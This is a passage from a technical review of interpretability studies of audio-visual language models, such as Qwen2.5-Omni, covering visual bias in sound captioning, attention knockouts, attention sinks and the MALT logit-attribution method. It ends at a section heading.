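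The decoded words also have many more chances to be right. Ten seconds of sound takes up about 250 tokens, so decoding five layers gives about 1,250 words, and a single "horse" among them could count as a success. Scoring the same words against another clip's description would show how many matches arise by chance, but Selvakumar and colleagues do not report such a control. They do report that correct sounds appeared among the decoded words even when the caption left them out. In a conflict clip, the picture is unlikely to have supplied those words, so the model had probably recognised at least some of the sounds it omitted.

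Meaningful words appear mainly in the last five layers. The logit lens finds only information that is already in the form the model uses to predict words, so the earlier audio vectors may represent the same sounds in another form. These include the vectors in layers 0–5, which receive the most attention.

The information could still be harder to use because it appears late, leaving few layers in which it can affect the caption. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) tests a similar idea in audio language models given speech and text that disagree. It reports that acoustic information is "not absent under conflict, but instead suppressed", and that copying audio vectors from late layers back into earlier ones gives the audio more influence on the answer. The study covers only what is literally said in the speech, but the same procedure could show whether Qwen2.5-Omni would describe more sounds if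 they were in word-like form in earlier layers.

### Blocking audio and video

Decoding shows that the information exists, but not whether the model uses it. In the knockout experiments, Selvakumar and colleagues stopped the caption's words from attending to either the audio or the video tokens. Each knockout covered a window of nine neighbouring layers, which they moved through the network. They also changed the prompt, asking the model to "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear".

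The table gives the largest approximate change in score.

| Clips | Description requested | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | What is seen | No clear change | −10% |
| Matched | What is heard | −10% | −10% |
| Conflict | What is seen | No clear change | −40% |
| Conflict | What is heard | −50% | +50% |

In matched clips, blocking one input does little harm because the other often supplies the same information.

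In conflict clips, the model can't infer the sound from the picture. Blocking audio in these clips gradually lowers the audio score from the middle layers onwards, by up to half in the final layers. The model therefore does use the soundtrack when it describes the audio. The drop is unlikely to come from general disruption, because the same blocking leaves descriptions of the picture intact.

Blocking video in the final layers raises the audio score by about half, which Selvakumar and colleagues take as evidence that vision actively suppresses audio there. The score probably rises mainly because the video tokens were pushing the model towards words for visible things, and without them words for sounds become more likely. In that case, video outweighs audio in the choice of the next word but does not erase the sound from the audio vectors. The audio's larger share of attention probably matters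 less. If video had 40% of the attention, removing it would multiply every other weight by 1.67, so audio with 1% would still have only 1.67%.

The score may also rise without the model reporting any more real sounds. If blocking the video stops the model from inventing a bark, the judge has one fewer error to penalise. Counting reported real sounds and invented sounds separately would show how much of the improvement comes from better use of the audio.

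It is also unclear how complete the recovery is. Selvakumar and colleagues write on their project page that blocking raises the score by about 50%, close to the score for matched clips. But raising a score of 23% by half gives only 34.5%, far below the 60% for matched clips. For the claim to hold, the score before blocking must already have been about two thirds of the matched score, compared with 38% under the original prompt. If so, asking only about the sound removes much of the problem.

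One of the paper's examples, from VideoLLaMA, has the same problem. The video shows a dog chasing a chicken, while the soundtrack contains typing. When asked what it sees and hears, the model reports barking and scores 0. When the video is blocked, it reports typing and scores 1, but the prompt also changes to ask only what it hears. The example doesn't show whether blocking the video or changing the prompt made the difference.

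The effect of blocking video varies between models. Selvakumar and colleagues report in their supplement that it drastically improved VideoLLaMA 2.1's descriptions of conflicting sound. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less, and blocking video helped it even on matched clips. They suggest that audio and video may influence MiniCPM-o 2.6's captions over more than nine layers, in which case blocking a single nine-layer window would not remove all of that influence.

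### Little attention, large effect

The attention curves and the knockouts seem to contradict each other. Blocking audio does the most harm in the final layers, where it gets almost no attention, and little harm in the early layers, where it gets up to half of the attention.

The change of prompt is one possible explanation. The attention curves come from prompts to describe both the video and the sound, while the harmful knockouts come from prompts to describe the sound alone. Attention to audio in the late layers may be much higher in the second task, but Selvakumar and colleagues report no curves for it.

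The averages could also hide useful attention to audio if a few words that name sounds, or a few specialised heads, account for nearly all of it. Even a small attention weight can matter if it multiplies a long value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues' work on BERT implies. A knockout also removes the contributions of nine layers at once, so several small effects can add up to a large one.

A simpler explanation for the weak effect of early knockouts is that the model can still attend to the audio in the final layers unless the knockout window reaches them. The high attention to audio in early layers may be useful but replaceable, or it may contribute little.

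Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring attention under the prompt "describe what you hear", using only conflict clips and only the words that name real sounds. If audio still received almost no attention in the final layers, neither the prompt nor the averaging over words could explain the contradiction.

This result may apply only to captioning. Suharitdamrong and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions, give an opposing account of the late layers in the same 3B model. A difference between the two tasks would fit the finding for images that longer outputs need the input in deeper layers than one-token answers do.

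### Comparison with a vision-only model

Selvakumar and colleagues next tested whether the preference for the picture was left over from vision-language training. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the audio, then gave the picture and the text written so far to Qwen2.5-VL, which receives no audio. At each step, they checked how highly Qwen2.5-VL ranked the token Qwen2.5-Omni chose.

Of the tokens that described sounds, 66.06% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice, 19.30% were its second or third, and 14.63% ranked lower. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are largely predictable from vision alone and that audio contributes little to them.

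One example that supports this reading pairs a picture of a helicopter over a city with a soundtrack containing a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni writes that the sound of the helicopter is "clear and distinct", and Qwen2.5-VL's first choices are the same words. The caption also mentions a child speaking, and there the two models' choices differ. Qwen2.5-Omni attends strongly to the part of the picture showing the helicopter when it writes the phrase about it, so attention and the comparison between models support the same conclusion in this case.

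The overall figures are weaker evidence because they cover all 500 clips, including the matched ones. In a matched clip with a barking dog, both models may predict "barking", even if Qwen2.5-Omni relied entirely on the sound. Suppose the matched and conflict clips contributed equal numbers of sound words, and every one from the matched clips was Qwen2.5-VL's first choice. Only 32% of those from the conflict clips would then need to be first choices to produce the overall 66%. The actual share for conflict clips is probably higher, but a separate result for those clips would show whether it is.

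Qwen2.5-VL also receives the earlier words of the description, so after "a baby is" it could predict "crying" without using the picture. Repeating the comparison without the picture would show how many of the matches depend on vision rather than on the earlier words.

The comparison method comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which used it to study how training as an assistant changes a text model. In that study, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens were the original model's top-ranked prediction, and 92.2% were in its top three. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni's sound words are lower, at 66.06% and 85.36%. The text study is only a rough comparison because it counts all tokens, including many that are easy to predict, but it does show that high agreement is common between related language models.

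### Whether training causes the bias

High agreement with a vision-only model cannot show where the bias came from. Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni may have inherited it from a vision-language model or learned it from data dominated by images. They call Qwen2.5-VL its base model, but according to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-Omni's language model started from the text-only Qwen2.5, and only its vision encoder came from Qwen2.5-VL.

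InternOmni is a better test of inheritance because its developers did build it from a vision-language model, InternVL. InternVL ranked 70.62% of InternOmni's sound-related tokens first, only 4.6 percentage points more than for the Qwen pair. Building one model from the other therefore seems to add little to their agreement, although the models and their captions differ in other ways.

The training data offer more support. In its second stage of training, Qwen2.5-Omni received 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio data and 100 billion of video with sound. The data were weighted toward vision but still included a great deal of audio. Training on additional ordinary videos would not necessarily teach the model to check the soundtrack, because it can often predict the right sound from the picture.

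Retraining a model and measuring the change is a stronger test. In *Listening without Looking* (Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues, 2025), the captioning model LAVCap had the opposite bias, towards sound, after training on AudioCaps, whose captions mainly describe sounds. Ishikawa and colleagues scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches reference captions. Swapping in other clips' soundtracks lowered the score by 83%, while swapping the pictures lowered it by 30%. After they retrained the model on captions of both sound and picture, swapping the soundtracks lowered the score by 79% and swapping the pictures lowered it by 93%.

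The retrained model depended more on the picture. But the reference captions in the second test also describe the picture, so even an unchanged model's score could drop more when the picture is wrong. The experiment shows that training captions influence what a model describes, but not, by itself, that the same process produced the visual bias in Qwen2.5-Omni.

In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) tried to correct that bias in VideoLLaMA2. They trained it on clips with swapped sound to favor descriptions of the actual soundtrack over descriptions of the picture. They also trained it to assign a lower probability to a caption once the sound supporting it had been replaced. They then asked the model to describe only the sound and scored its descriptions with CIDEr, multiplied here by 100.

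| Training | Own soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| Extra training on ordinary captions | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| Preference training with noisy inputs | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Preference training including swapped soundtracks | 43.6 | 30.6 |

Ordinary captions helped only a little, which fits the idea that a model needs examples where relying on the picture leads to the wrong answer. This is the best evidence here that training can cause or correct the bias, though correcting the bias does not prove what caused it.

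The result also complicates the account in which vision suppresses audio in the language model's late layers. Baid and colleagues changed only the projector between the audio encoder and the language model, and left the language model's own parameters unchanged. The better audio vectors were enough to more than double the score on swapped clips. VideoLLaMA2's original audio vectors may have contained recognisable information about the sounds, as the decoding results for version 2.1 suggest, but in a form that influenced the output less than the picture did.

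The correction may not carry over fully to other models. Baid and colleagues also trained small additions to the language model in Qwen2.5-Omni, but accuracy on questions about misleading pictures rose only from 66.7% to 69.3%. Training a model to make one kind of check also doesn't necessarily teach it another. Wen and colleagues found that training Qwen3-Omni to detect when sound and picture were out of sync barely improved its recognition of missing or swapped sound until they added examples of those too.

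## Question answering: strong attention to video that carries no information

In tests posted in June 2026, Suharitdamrong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 3B multiple-choice questions and found that its last layers paid a lot of attention to the video, but blocking that attention made no difference to accuracy. Their conclusion differs from that of the captioning experiments, which suggest that the same model combines sound and picture in its last layers.

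Most of the questions come from AV-SpeakerBench, a set of clips of people talking. A typical question identifies a moment through one modality and asks about the other. For example, to answer what a man in a blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket, the model has to find the moment in the video and the answer in the audio. The model chooses among four options and replies with a single letter. It answered 42.24% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

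### A jump in attention at layer 31

The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. In most of them, the last position attends mainly to the system prompt and the question, and its attention to audio and video fades with depth. At layer 31, its attention to video jumps and stays high through the final layer. From the attention curve alone, the model seems to use the video just before it answers.

In the attention maps, however, nearly all the extra attention goes to a few video tokens, usually the first token of a frame. A frame has up to 144 tokens, and the first presumably covers the top left corner, whatever the picture shows there.

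Suharitdamrong and colleagues identify these tokens as attention sinks because their vectors are much longer than those of other tokens, with the largest values in dimensions 318, 1874 and 1819. A sink in the system prompt has its largest values in the same three dimensions. Kang and colleagues had already found that visual sinks in image models have their largest values in the same dimensions as the token that starts a text. They trace these dimensions to the language model's original training on text, so the large values are not a response to the picture.

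The sink in the system prompt is present by layer 15. The video sinks appear later, at layer 31, together with the jump in attention. At layer 30, no video token has an unusually long vector.

### Blocking the clip in the last layers

A token that looks like a sink could still pass on useful information. To test this, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention to the clip in layers 31 to 35 and measured accuracy.

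| Attention blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| From the last position to video | 42.24% |
| From all text positions to video | 42.31% |
| From all text positions to video and audio | 42.52% |

The block has to cover every text position. If it covered only the last one, the question's tokens could still pick up information from the video and pass it on. The rise to 42.52% amounts to about three questions in a thousand, so it is not evidence of an improvement.

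The model is not very accurate on these questions, but it scores 17 points above guessing, so the test could have shown harm if the model had needed the clip in these layers. Accuracy hides individual answers that change in opposite directions, but the knockout experiments below, which measure the probability of each answer, are consistent with this result.

Yoo and colleagues found that suppressing the sink pattern in a related model lowered accuracy, but the masks here leave the sink in the system prompt untouched. The text positions can still put their spare attention weight there, which may be why they do not need the sinks in the video.

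Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that audio and visual information does not flow through the deep layers. More precisely, the text positions need no further information from the clip's tokens after layer 30. Information that reached the text positions earlier still passes through the last layers in the vectors at those positions.

### The route through the question

To find where the information does move, the researchers applied attention knockout over windows of seven layers. They used only questions the model had answered correctly and measured the relative change in the probability of the chosen letter.

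In the early-to-middle layers, the clip's tokens exchange information. Blocking video frames from attending to one another lowered the probability in almost every task, but blocking audio chunks from attending to one another had little effect, perhaps because the audio encoder had already combined the sound over time.

Exchange between audio and video mattered mainly in tasks that need the two to be closely aligned, such as recognising what a particular person says. Most of the effect came from audio positions attending to video, probably because video frames come before their matching sound in the token order and so cannot attend to it.

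In the middle layers, the question's tokens take in information from both audio and video, and in the late layers the last position takes that information from the question's tokens. Blocking the last position from attending directly to audio or video had almost no effect at any depth.

Information from the clip gathers at the letter of the correct option in the question. Some of it gets there directly, and some passes through the wording of the question first. The analysis covers only questions the model answered correctly, so the correct option is always the one the model chose. When the model makes a mistake, the information may reach the wrong option by the same route.

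The contribution of each modality depends on the task. Recognizing speech and judging whether a particular person speaks relied on both audio and video, while questions about visible actions relied mainly on video. On three visual tasks from VideoMME, another set of video questions, almost the whole effect came from video. The effects were also larger when the input contained more information. In the speech recognition task, blocking video from the question lowered the probability by about 10% when the model received two frames per second and by 4.2% when it received one.

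The model also relied mainly on video for questions about how people speak, such as who speaks most quietly, which is harder to explain. Suharitdamrong and colleagues point out that the options describe people by their appearance, so the model has to match "the man with glasses" to someone on screen. This explains why the picture matters, but not why the sound matters so little. Guessing may be part of the reason. If the model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, an accuracy of 42% implies that nearly half of its correct answers are guesses, which blocking the sound would not necessarily change.

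The overall route was the same at other frame rates and at a lower image resolution. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and in two sizes of Video-SALMONN2 Plus.

### When the question carries the wrong information

The route can also bring in misleading information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Devils in Question Relay*, studied questions from AVHBench in which one modality suggests something that is absent from the other. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reports piano music when a piano is visible but the soundtrack contains only speech. The model could tell which modality a question was about in 99.85% of cases, so misunderstanding the question does not explain such errors.

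For the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the misleading modality either from the question's tokens or from the last position of the prompt. At every layer tested from 10 to 20, blocking it from the question's tokens raised the output logit of the correct answer more than blocking it from the last position did. They also used the logit lens to measure how strongly the question's tokens pointed to the falsely reported object. Blocking weakened that signal in more than 90% of the examples at each layer. An ordinary attention figure would not show this influence, because it counts attention to the question as attention to text.

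### When the question does not come last

The question's position in the sequence seems to matter more than the fact that it is text. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this with AV-Odyssey, in which the model matches a sound to one of four images, or an image to one of four sounds. In the most common layout, the four candidates come first, then the question, then the sound or image to match, and finally the option letters.

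Here, information flows from the candidates and the question to the item to match, and then, in the late layers, from that item to the last position. A second route runs from the candidates to the option letters, and from those to the last position. The letters also compete with one another, since blocking the wrong ones raised the probability of the correct answer.

Late attention to audio or images therefore carries useful information in this layout. The finding that it carries none applies to a single clip followed by a question, and researchers would have to test other layouts separately.

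### Discarding the clip

If the question tokens already hold the information needed from the clip, the model should be able to finish answering without the clip. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this by deleting the audio and video tokens after layer 26, so that the last nine layers ran without them. In one version, they also deleted the wording of the question after layer 29, leaving only the answer options. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "everything" refers to this version.

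| Questions | Nothing discarded | Audio discarded | Video discarded | Everything discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50.25 | 50.25 | 50.75 | 49.75 |
| Visual recognition | 46.58 | 47.55 | 46.10 | 46.59 |
| Counting visible things | 43.90 | 44.39 | 43.90 | 42.93 |
| Counting in speech | 26.39 | 26.74 | 26.74 | 26.04 |
| WorldSense, all categories | 45.75 | 45.94 | 45.85 | 46.23 |

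This test is stricter than masking from layer 31 because it starts four layers earlier, but no accuracy in the table changes by more than one percentage point. The rise on WorldSense is five more correct answers out of 1,047 questions. The result for counting in speech is weak evidence, since the model was close to guessing even before masking.

Among the 26 WorldSense categories, accuracy fell most on questions about text and diagrams when everything was discarded, from 51.22% to 46.34%. That is a difference of only two questions out of 41, but it fits the earlier finding that image models need the image tokens for longer when they have to read words in a picture.

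Discarding everything cut the time to process the AV-SpeakerBench input by only about 9%, because the model still processes the whole clip in the first 27 layers.

### Information held in sink tokens

The masking test shows that the text positions don't need the video sinks after layer 30, but the sinks may still hold information. In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) searched video tokens for information about the sound and audio tokens for information about the picture, and found most of it in tokens they classify as sinks.

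The researchers chose clips in which one modality determines the model's answer. In an audio-dominant clip, the model picks the same answer from 20 options whether it gets the full clip or only the sound, but a different answer when it gets only the picture. The researchers replaced the sound with zeros, then copied the vectors of selected video tokens from the run with sound into the run without it. If this made the original answer more likely again, those video tokens must have contained information from the sound.

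The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on 315 audio-dominant clips.

| Video tokens restored | Number of tokens | Rise in probability of the original answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 7.83 |
| Sinks | 605 | 6.99 |
| Random tokens | 605 | 4.05 |
| Tokens showing the object | 580 | 3.53 |
| Sinks favoured by audio tokens | 302 | 6.57 |
| Sinks favoured by video tokens | 302 | 0.89 |

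Restoring the sinks recovered nearly 90% of the effect of restoring every video token. Almost all of this recovery came from the half of the sinks that received relatively more attention from audio tokens. Attention helped to locate the sound information here, but it does not explain how the information got there, because when an audio token attends to a video token, information moves from the video token to the audio token. The sound information in the video token must have arrived some other way, for instance when the video token attended to earlier audio.

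Video tokens seem to store only a small part of the sound information. In the 7B model, restoring all the video tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 9.61 points, while restoring the audio tokens raised it by 63.72 points.

Jung and colleagues also count many more tokens as sinks than the few that stand out at layer 31. They apply a threshold like that of Kang and colleagues in every layer, using dimensions 318 and 1874 for the 3B model, and keep the tokens that pass it most often. The table shows that this classifies 42% of all video tokens as sinks. Yoo and colleagues found that such a threshold can include patches that show the object in the question, so it is less surprising that some of these sinks hold useful information.

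The two studies are compatible. Jung and colleagues found that the exchange between audio and video was strongest in the middle layers of the 7B model, where information from the clip also moves into the question's tokens. Video tokens can hold information about the sound in those layers and still be unnecessary in the late layers, once the relevant information has reached the question's tokens.

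### The disagreement with the captioning study

Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the 3B model integrates sound and picture in its deepest layers, because knockouts there changed its captions most. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that this apparent integration may instead reflect attention to sinks. They add that captioning and question answering may use different routes in the late layers.

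Sinks could explain some of the late attention to video in captioning, but probably not all of it. Attention to video is already substantial well before layer 31, where the video sinks first appear with multiple-choice questions. Unless the sinks form earlier during captioning, the rise before that layer must have another cause.

Attention sinks explain the knockout results even less well, because the knockout experiments measured captions rather than attention. On clips with swapped soundtracks, blocking audio harmed descriptions of the sound but not of the picture. If the late layers attended only to uninformative tokens, blocking attention to those tokens should not have such a selective effect.

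The two studies blocked almost the same layers. A nine-layer knockout window centred on layer 31 covers layers 27 to 35, the same layers that ran without audio or video tokens in the discarding test. Removing those tokens barely affected multiple-choice answers, whereas knockouts in the final layers damaged captions of swapped clips more than knockouts elsewhere did.

The form of the answer may explain much of this difference. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so the model can gather evidence at the right option before the late layers and then only has to output one letter. The prompt "describe what you hear" lists no possible answers and has few tokens in which to store details. A caption also contains dozens of words, each of which may need different information from the clip. Cascone and colleagues find that in short captions by the same model, video positions directly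 supply much of the output logit for words that name the source of a sound.

The soundtracks differ too. AV-SpeakerBench clips keep their original sound, and knockouts did little harm to captions of clips that also kept theirs. In such clips, one modality can often substitute for the other. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many AV-SpeakerBench questions need a particular modality. For example, a viewer usually cannot tell from the picture what someone says.

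*Devils in Question Relay* comes closer to combining the two settings with a captioning test on mismatched clips. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni 7B to describe only the sound. They shifted the vectors of either the question's tokens or the prompt's last position towards the requested modality. Shifting the question's tokens raised the average score from a GPT-4.1 judge from 3.12 to 3.76, while shifting the last position lowered it slightly, to 3.05.

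The question's tokens therefore affect captions as well as multiple-choice answers. But the last position of the prompt produces only the first word of the caption, and every later word could still attend to the clip, so the test does not rule out the direct late route that Selvakumar and colleagues found.

The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* examined VideoLLaMA2, which has 28 layers, on clips whose sound and picture conflict. The attention heads involved in resolving the conflict were concentrated in layers 15 to 18, but the model's answer did not settle until about layer 25. Sound and picture can interact in the middle of a network and still influence the choice of words near the end.

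To settle the disagreement, researchers could give Qwen2.5-Omni 3B the same clips with original and swapped soundtracks, and ask for both a multiple-choice answer and a free description of the sound. They would block attention to the clip from all text positions, including the words the model generates, in layers 27 to 35. If only the descriptions got worse, with both kinds of soundtrack, the form of the answer would explain the disagreement. If both tasks got worse, but only on swapped clips, the conflict between sound and picture would explain it.

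To test the explanation based on sinks, they could ask for descriptions of the picture and block the video sinks separately from the other video tokens:

| Video tokens blocked in the late layers | If sinks explain the captioning result | If caption words use the video's content |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sinks | Captions change | Captions barely change |
| All except the sinks | Captions barely change | Captions change |

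## Tracing each generated word back to audio or video

A model that writes "a dog barks" may draw on the video for "dog" and on the audio for "barks". A single score for the whole caption can hide this difference. In November 2026, Cascone and colleagues introduced MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), which splits the output logit of each generated word into contributions from video, audio and text.

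They had two objections to using attention weights to trace words back to audio or video. The model computes the weights before it chooses a word, so they are the same for "barks" as for "meows" or any other candidate. The weights also don't reflect the content read at each position, as Kobayashi and colleagues had pointed out for BERT.

### From the output logit back to the clip

A word's output logit measures how far the model's final vector extends in a direction specific to that word, so anything that moves the vector in that direction raises the logit.

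The final vector is a running sum. Each layer adds the output of its attention step and then the output of a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. MALT starts from the word's direction at the last layer and works backward. It adjusts the direction at each block so that it still measures the effect on the same logit. At every attention step, it gives each position *p* a contribution to the word *y*:

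$$c_y^{(l)}(p)=\sum_h \alpha_{r,p}^{(l,h)}\,\big\langle R_y^{(l)},\,W_O^{(l,h)}v_p^{(l,h)}\big\rangle$$

Here *r* is the position from which the model predicts the word, and α is the attention weight from *r* to *p* in layer *l* and head *h*. Wv is the content read at *p*, in the form that the head adds to the running sum. R is the word's direction at that layer. The angle brackets measure how far the content pushes the prediction towards the word, and the value is negative if it pushes away.

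Suppose a clip shows a cat while the soundtrack contains barking, and one head gives equal attention to an audio position and a video position:

| | Attention weight | Push towards "barks" | Contribution to "barks" | Push towards "meows" | Contribution to "meows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio position | 0.2 | +10 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| Video position | 0.2 | −5 | −1 | +15 | +3 |

The attention weights are equal, but the audio raises the logit of "barks" by 2 and the video lowers it by 1. For "meows", the weights are the same and the signs are reversed.

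MALT then adds up the contributions over all heads and layers, and over all positions of each source:

$$\ell(y)=C_{\text{video}}+C_{\text{audio}}+C_{\text{prompt}}+C_{\text{earlier words}}+C_{\text{non-source}}+E$$

*E* is the direct contribution of the input vector at position *r*. The non-source term has two parts. One comes from a constant that six of the nine models tested add to every value vector. Since each head's attention weights sum to 1, this constant enters the output in full however the head distributes its attention, so it can't be attributed to any position. The other part comes from positions before the clip, such as the system prompt, which cannot contain anything about the clip because of the causal mask.

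The non-source term is large. It makes up 38–88% of the logit in models with the constant and 13–22% in those without it.

### Why an exact sum is not enough

Across 74,771 generated tokens, the contributions added up to the model's actual logit with an average error of 0.11%, due to rounding. Cascone and colleagues stress that this confirms the arithmetic is accurate but doesn't show that the attribution is faithful.

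The sum is exact because MALT holds fixed the attention weights, the scaling factors that normalise each vector, and part of the gating in the feed-forward blocks, even though these all depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already proposed fixing the attention weights and scaling factors. As a result, if a bark makes the model attend to the frame with the dog, MALT assigns credit to the frame but none to the bark for directing attention there.

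The feed-forward blocks multiply two signals, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a product. MALT splits it equally, but other splits give different attributions with exactly the same total. For words describing sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, moving from one extreme split to the other raises video's share of the logit from 21% to 37% and lowers the non-source share from 59% to 23%. Video still contributes more than audio in every model under every split tested, so that ranking is more reliable than the size of any share.

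Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a related result for methods such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on baseline inputs. For models as flexible as neural networks, such attributions can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output would change if an input changed. MALT does not use a baseline, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the remedy they recommend, changing the input and running the model again, is also the natural way to check MALT.

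### Words for sources and words for sounds

Cascone and colleagues asked nine models to caption 300 videos whose sound events had labels such as "frog croaking". They looked for caption words that matched the labels or their synonyms, and separated words for the source ("frog") from words for the sound ("croaking"). They report contributions for the first token of each matched word.

| Model | Words for | Video's share of the logit | Audio's share of the logit | Words for which audio outweighs video |
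|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Sources | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| | Sounds | 26% | 9% | 19% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | Sources | 29% | 10% | 14% |
| | Sounds | 18% | 12% | 32% |
| Ola 7B | Sources | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| | Sounds | 14% | 10% | 40% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | Sources | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sounds | 29% | 1% | 0% |

In all nine models, video contributes more than audio overall, both to words for sounds and to words for sources. Audio's share is larger for sounds than for sources in every model, but it is still tiny in the two versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro.

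The category of sound words includes some that describe visible actions, such as "playing" in the label "playing banjo". The difference might be larger if the category included only words such as "croaking".

Sound words may also come later in a caption, when the model has more text to draw on. To check whether this explained the difference, Cascone and colleagues reweighted the sound words to match the caption positions of the source words. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, this reduced the share of sound words for which audio outweighed video from 19% to 14%, still well above the 5% for source words.

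Token count affects these contributions, as it does attention. When Cascone and colleagues divided each contribution by the number of positions, audio scored higher than video in eight of the nine models. The exception was VideoLLaMA2.1, which receives only eight frames. The researchers do not treat this per-position figure as a measure of importance.

The model's choice of word depends on differences between logits, so a large contribution to one word's logit doesn't necessarily explain why the model chose it. For example, audio that raises the logits of "barking" and "howling" equally doesn't help to decide between them. Cascone and colleagues therefore also traced the runner-up for each word and recorded which component most favoured the chosen word over it. For sound words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, that component was the non-source term in 41% of cases, video in 26%, audio in 19% and earlier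 words in 14%.

Audio was not the most frequent deciding component in any model. Cascone and colleagues suggest that the runner-up word is often close in meaning to the chosen one, so the soundtrack supports both. Audio may then narrow the choice to words for barking-like sounds, and other components may settle which one the model writes.

### Heard and seen events in swapped clips

Cascone and colleagues also swapped the soundtracks within 25 pairs of clips to make 50 clips with conflicting audio and video. In one, the video shows a person hammering nails while the soundtrack plays birdsong. The table gives average contributions in logit units.

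| Model | Words for the seen event: video / audio | Words for the heard event: video / audio | Captions that mention the heard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 8.32 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 5.90 | 28 of 50 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 7.76 / 0.22 | −0.49 / 7.65 | 16 of 50 |
| Ola 7B | 4.91 / 0.49 | −0.04 / 4.46 | 27 of 46 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 28.75 / 2.19 | 10.40 / 16.94 | 14 of 50 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 9.88 / 0.13 | Too few words | 3 of 50 |

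In all six models that named the heard event often enough to analyse, the words naming it drew mainly on audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio contributed 5.90 to these words, compared with 1.98 to event words in the original clips. Audio's small share on ordinary clips therefore does not mean the model is unable to use the soundtrack.

Selvakumar and colleagues attribute the visual bias in captions to vision actively suppressing audio. If the video positions suppressed words for sounds, their contributions to those words should be clearly negative. In five of the six models, however, these contributions averaged between −0.49 and 0.09, which fits better with video promoting words for visible things than with video suppressing words for sounds.

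But the figures cover only the sound words that the models wrote, and suppression may have kept others out of the captions. MALT would also miss any suppression in which the picture draws attention away from the soundtrack, because it takes the attention weights as given. MALT can trace any candidate word, so researchers could partly test for suppression by tracing "chirping" at the point where a model wrote "hammering" and checking whether video lowered the logit for "chirping".

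### When one source makes up for another

To check the contributions against the model's behaviour, Cascone and colleagues replaced the sound with silence or the video with black frames. They kept the original caption and measured how the logit of each matched word changed. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and omits the smaller components.

| Replacement | Words for | Video's contribution | Audio's contribution | Earlier words' contribution | Output logit |
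|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Sources | +0.69 | −0.66 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Silence | Sounds | +0.55 | −1.19 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Black frames | Sources | −7.02 | +3.17 | +1.36 | −3.30 |
| Black frames | Sounds | −3.99 | +1.83 | +1.11 | −1.94 |

When silence replaces the soundtrack, audio's contribution to source words falls by 0.66, but video's rises by 0.69 and the logit hardly changes. Someone who looked only at the logit could conclude that the soundtrack had contributed nothing. When black frames replace the video, the shift reverses, and audio's gain offsets almost half of video's loss.

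The model may compensate for missing sound by attending more to video, by changing the content at the video positions, or by responding to that content differently in later layers. MALT combines these changes in one number, so the table does not show which of them occur. Repeating the comparison with the original attention weights held fixed would show how much of the compensation depends on attention.

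The contribution of earlier words rises in all nine models under both replacements, probably in part because the caption still contains words the model wrote with the full clip. For example, "barking" remains likely after "a dog is", even in silence. The replay may therefore underestimate how much a missing soundtrack would change a caption written from scratch.

Removing both inputs gives another view of the compensation. For the median word in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the loss of both lowered the logit by 3.4 units more than the two separate losses added together. Cascone and colleagues therefore also calculated audio's effect as an average of two cases, one with the picture present and one with it black:

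$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[f(VA)-f(V)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(A)-f(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here *f* is the word's logit when the model receives the inputs in brackets. The sign of audio's contribution matched the sign of this average for 95% of words, compared with 48% for the effect of removing only the sound. But the correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the effect fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Signs probably match more often because silencing the audio does more harm when the picture is also missing, which makes nearly all the averages positive. The higher match rate is not evidence that MALT predicts the effect on individual words more precisely.

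The check fails for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Replacing the audio with silence lowered audio's contribution to sound words by 2.01, yet raised their logits by 2.98. Replacing it with faint white noise also raised them, by 3.54. For source words, silence raised the logit by 1.20 and noise lowered it by 2.15, so the direction of the effect depended on the replacement. Audio's original contributions had almost no correlation with the effect of either replacement.

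Cascone and colleagues conclude that neither replacement is a neutral way to remove sound from this model. That is plausible, but the contributions may also be misleading because the test uses raw logits, which can rise for every candidate word at once without making any of them more likely. Measuring the gap between the logits of the chosen word and the second-ranked word would rule out that explanation.

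### How MALT compares with attention weights

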